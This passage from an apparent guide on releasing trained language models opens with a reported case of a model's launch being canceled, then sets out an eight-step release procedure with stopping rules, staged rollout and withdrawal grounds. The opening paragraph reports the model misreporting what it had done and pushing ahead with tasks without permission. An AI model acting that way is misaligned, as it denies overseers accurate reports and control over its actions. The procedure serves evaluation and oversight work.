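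In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. The model had improved on laziness. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, it wasn't always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as a reason to block a launch.

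### A release procedure

A smaller team can follow much the same process with fewer judges.

1. **Write the rules before training.** Record who will judge, on which prompts, how many comparisons they will make, and the largest acceptable loss on each behavior that matters. Fix the number of comparisons too. Checking after each of five batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate of false positives from 5% to about 14%.
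2. **Set a stopping rule for the run.** For example, have an independent judge compare checkpoints with the current model at 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats from the reference model, and stop if the win rate is more than 3 points below its best at two checkpoints in a row. The rule shouldn't depend on the learned reward.
3. **Train several seeds if the budget allows.** With only one, the team can claim that this model is better, but not that the recipe is.
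4. **Compare recipes at equal KL divergence.** Otherwise a recipe may look better only because its policy moved farther. Ziegler and colleagues held their policies at 10 nats for happy stories and 6 for descriptive ones. Once the recipe is settled, the team can choose the best distance for release.
5. **Narrow the field cheaply, then test again.** Model judges and length-adjusted scores can reduce a dozen checkpoints to two or three. People who didn't label the training data should then compare these on new prompts, and the winner needs one more test on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
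6. **Read the answers.** If a fault appears in 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Readers should see the current model's answers alongside, and include some conversations in which the user is upset, mistaken or fishing for praise. If a reader has a doubt that nobody can name, the release waits until someone has turned it into a test.
7. **Release in stages.** Start with about 1% of users, then 10%, with several days at each stage. Judge each stage partly by measures that weren't in the reward, such as whether users come back to correct an answer or how experts rate a random sample of conversations.
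8. **Agree on grounds for withdrawal, and keep the old model ready.** The grounds might be a sycophancy rate twice the previous model's, or a single confirmed case of encouraging self-harm. One named person should be able to order the withdrawal without waiting for an explanation of the cause. A change to the model's instructions can limit harm within hours, but it has less effect than retraining, so it should only cover the time it takes to restore the old version.
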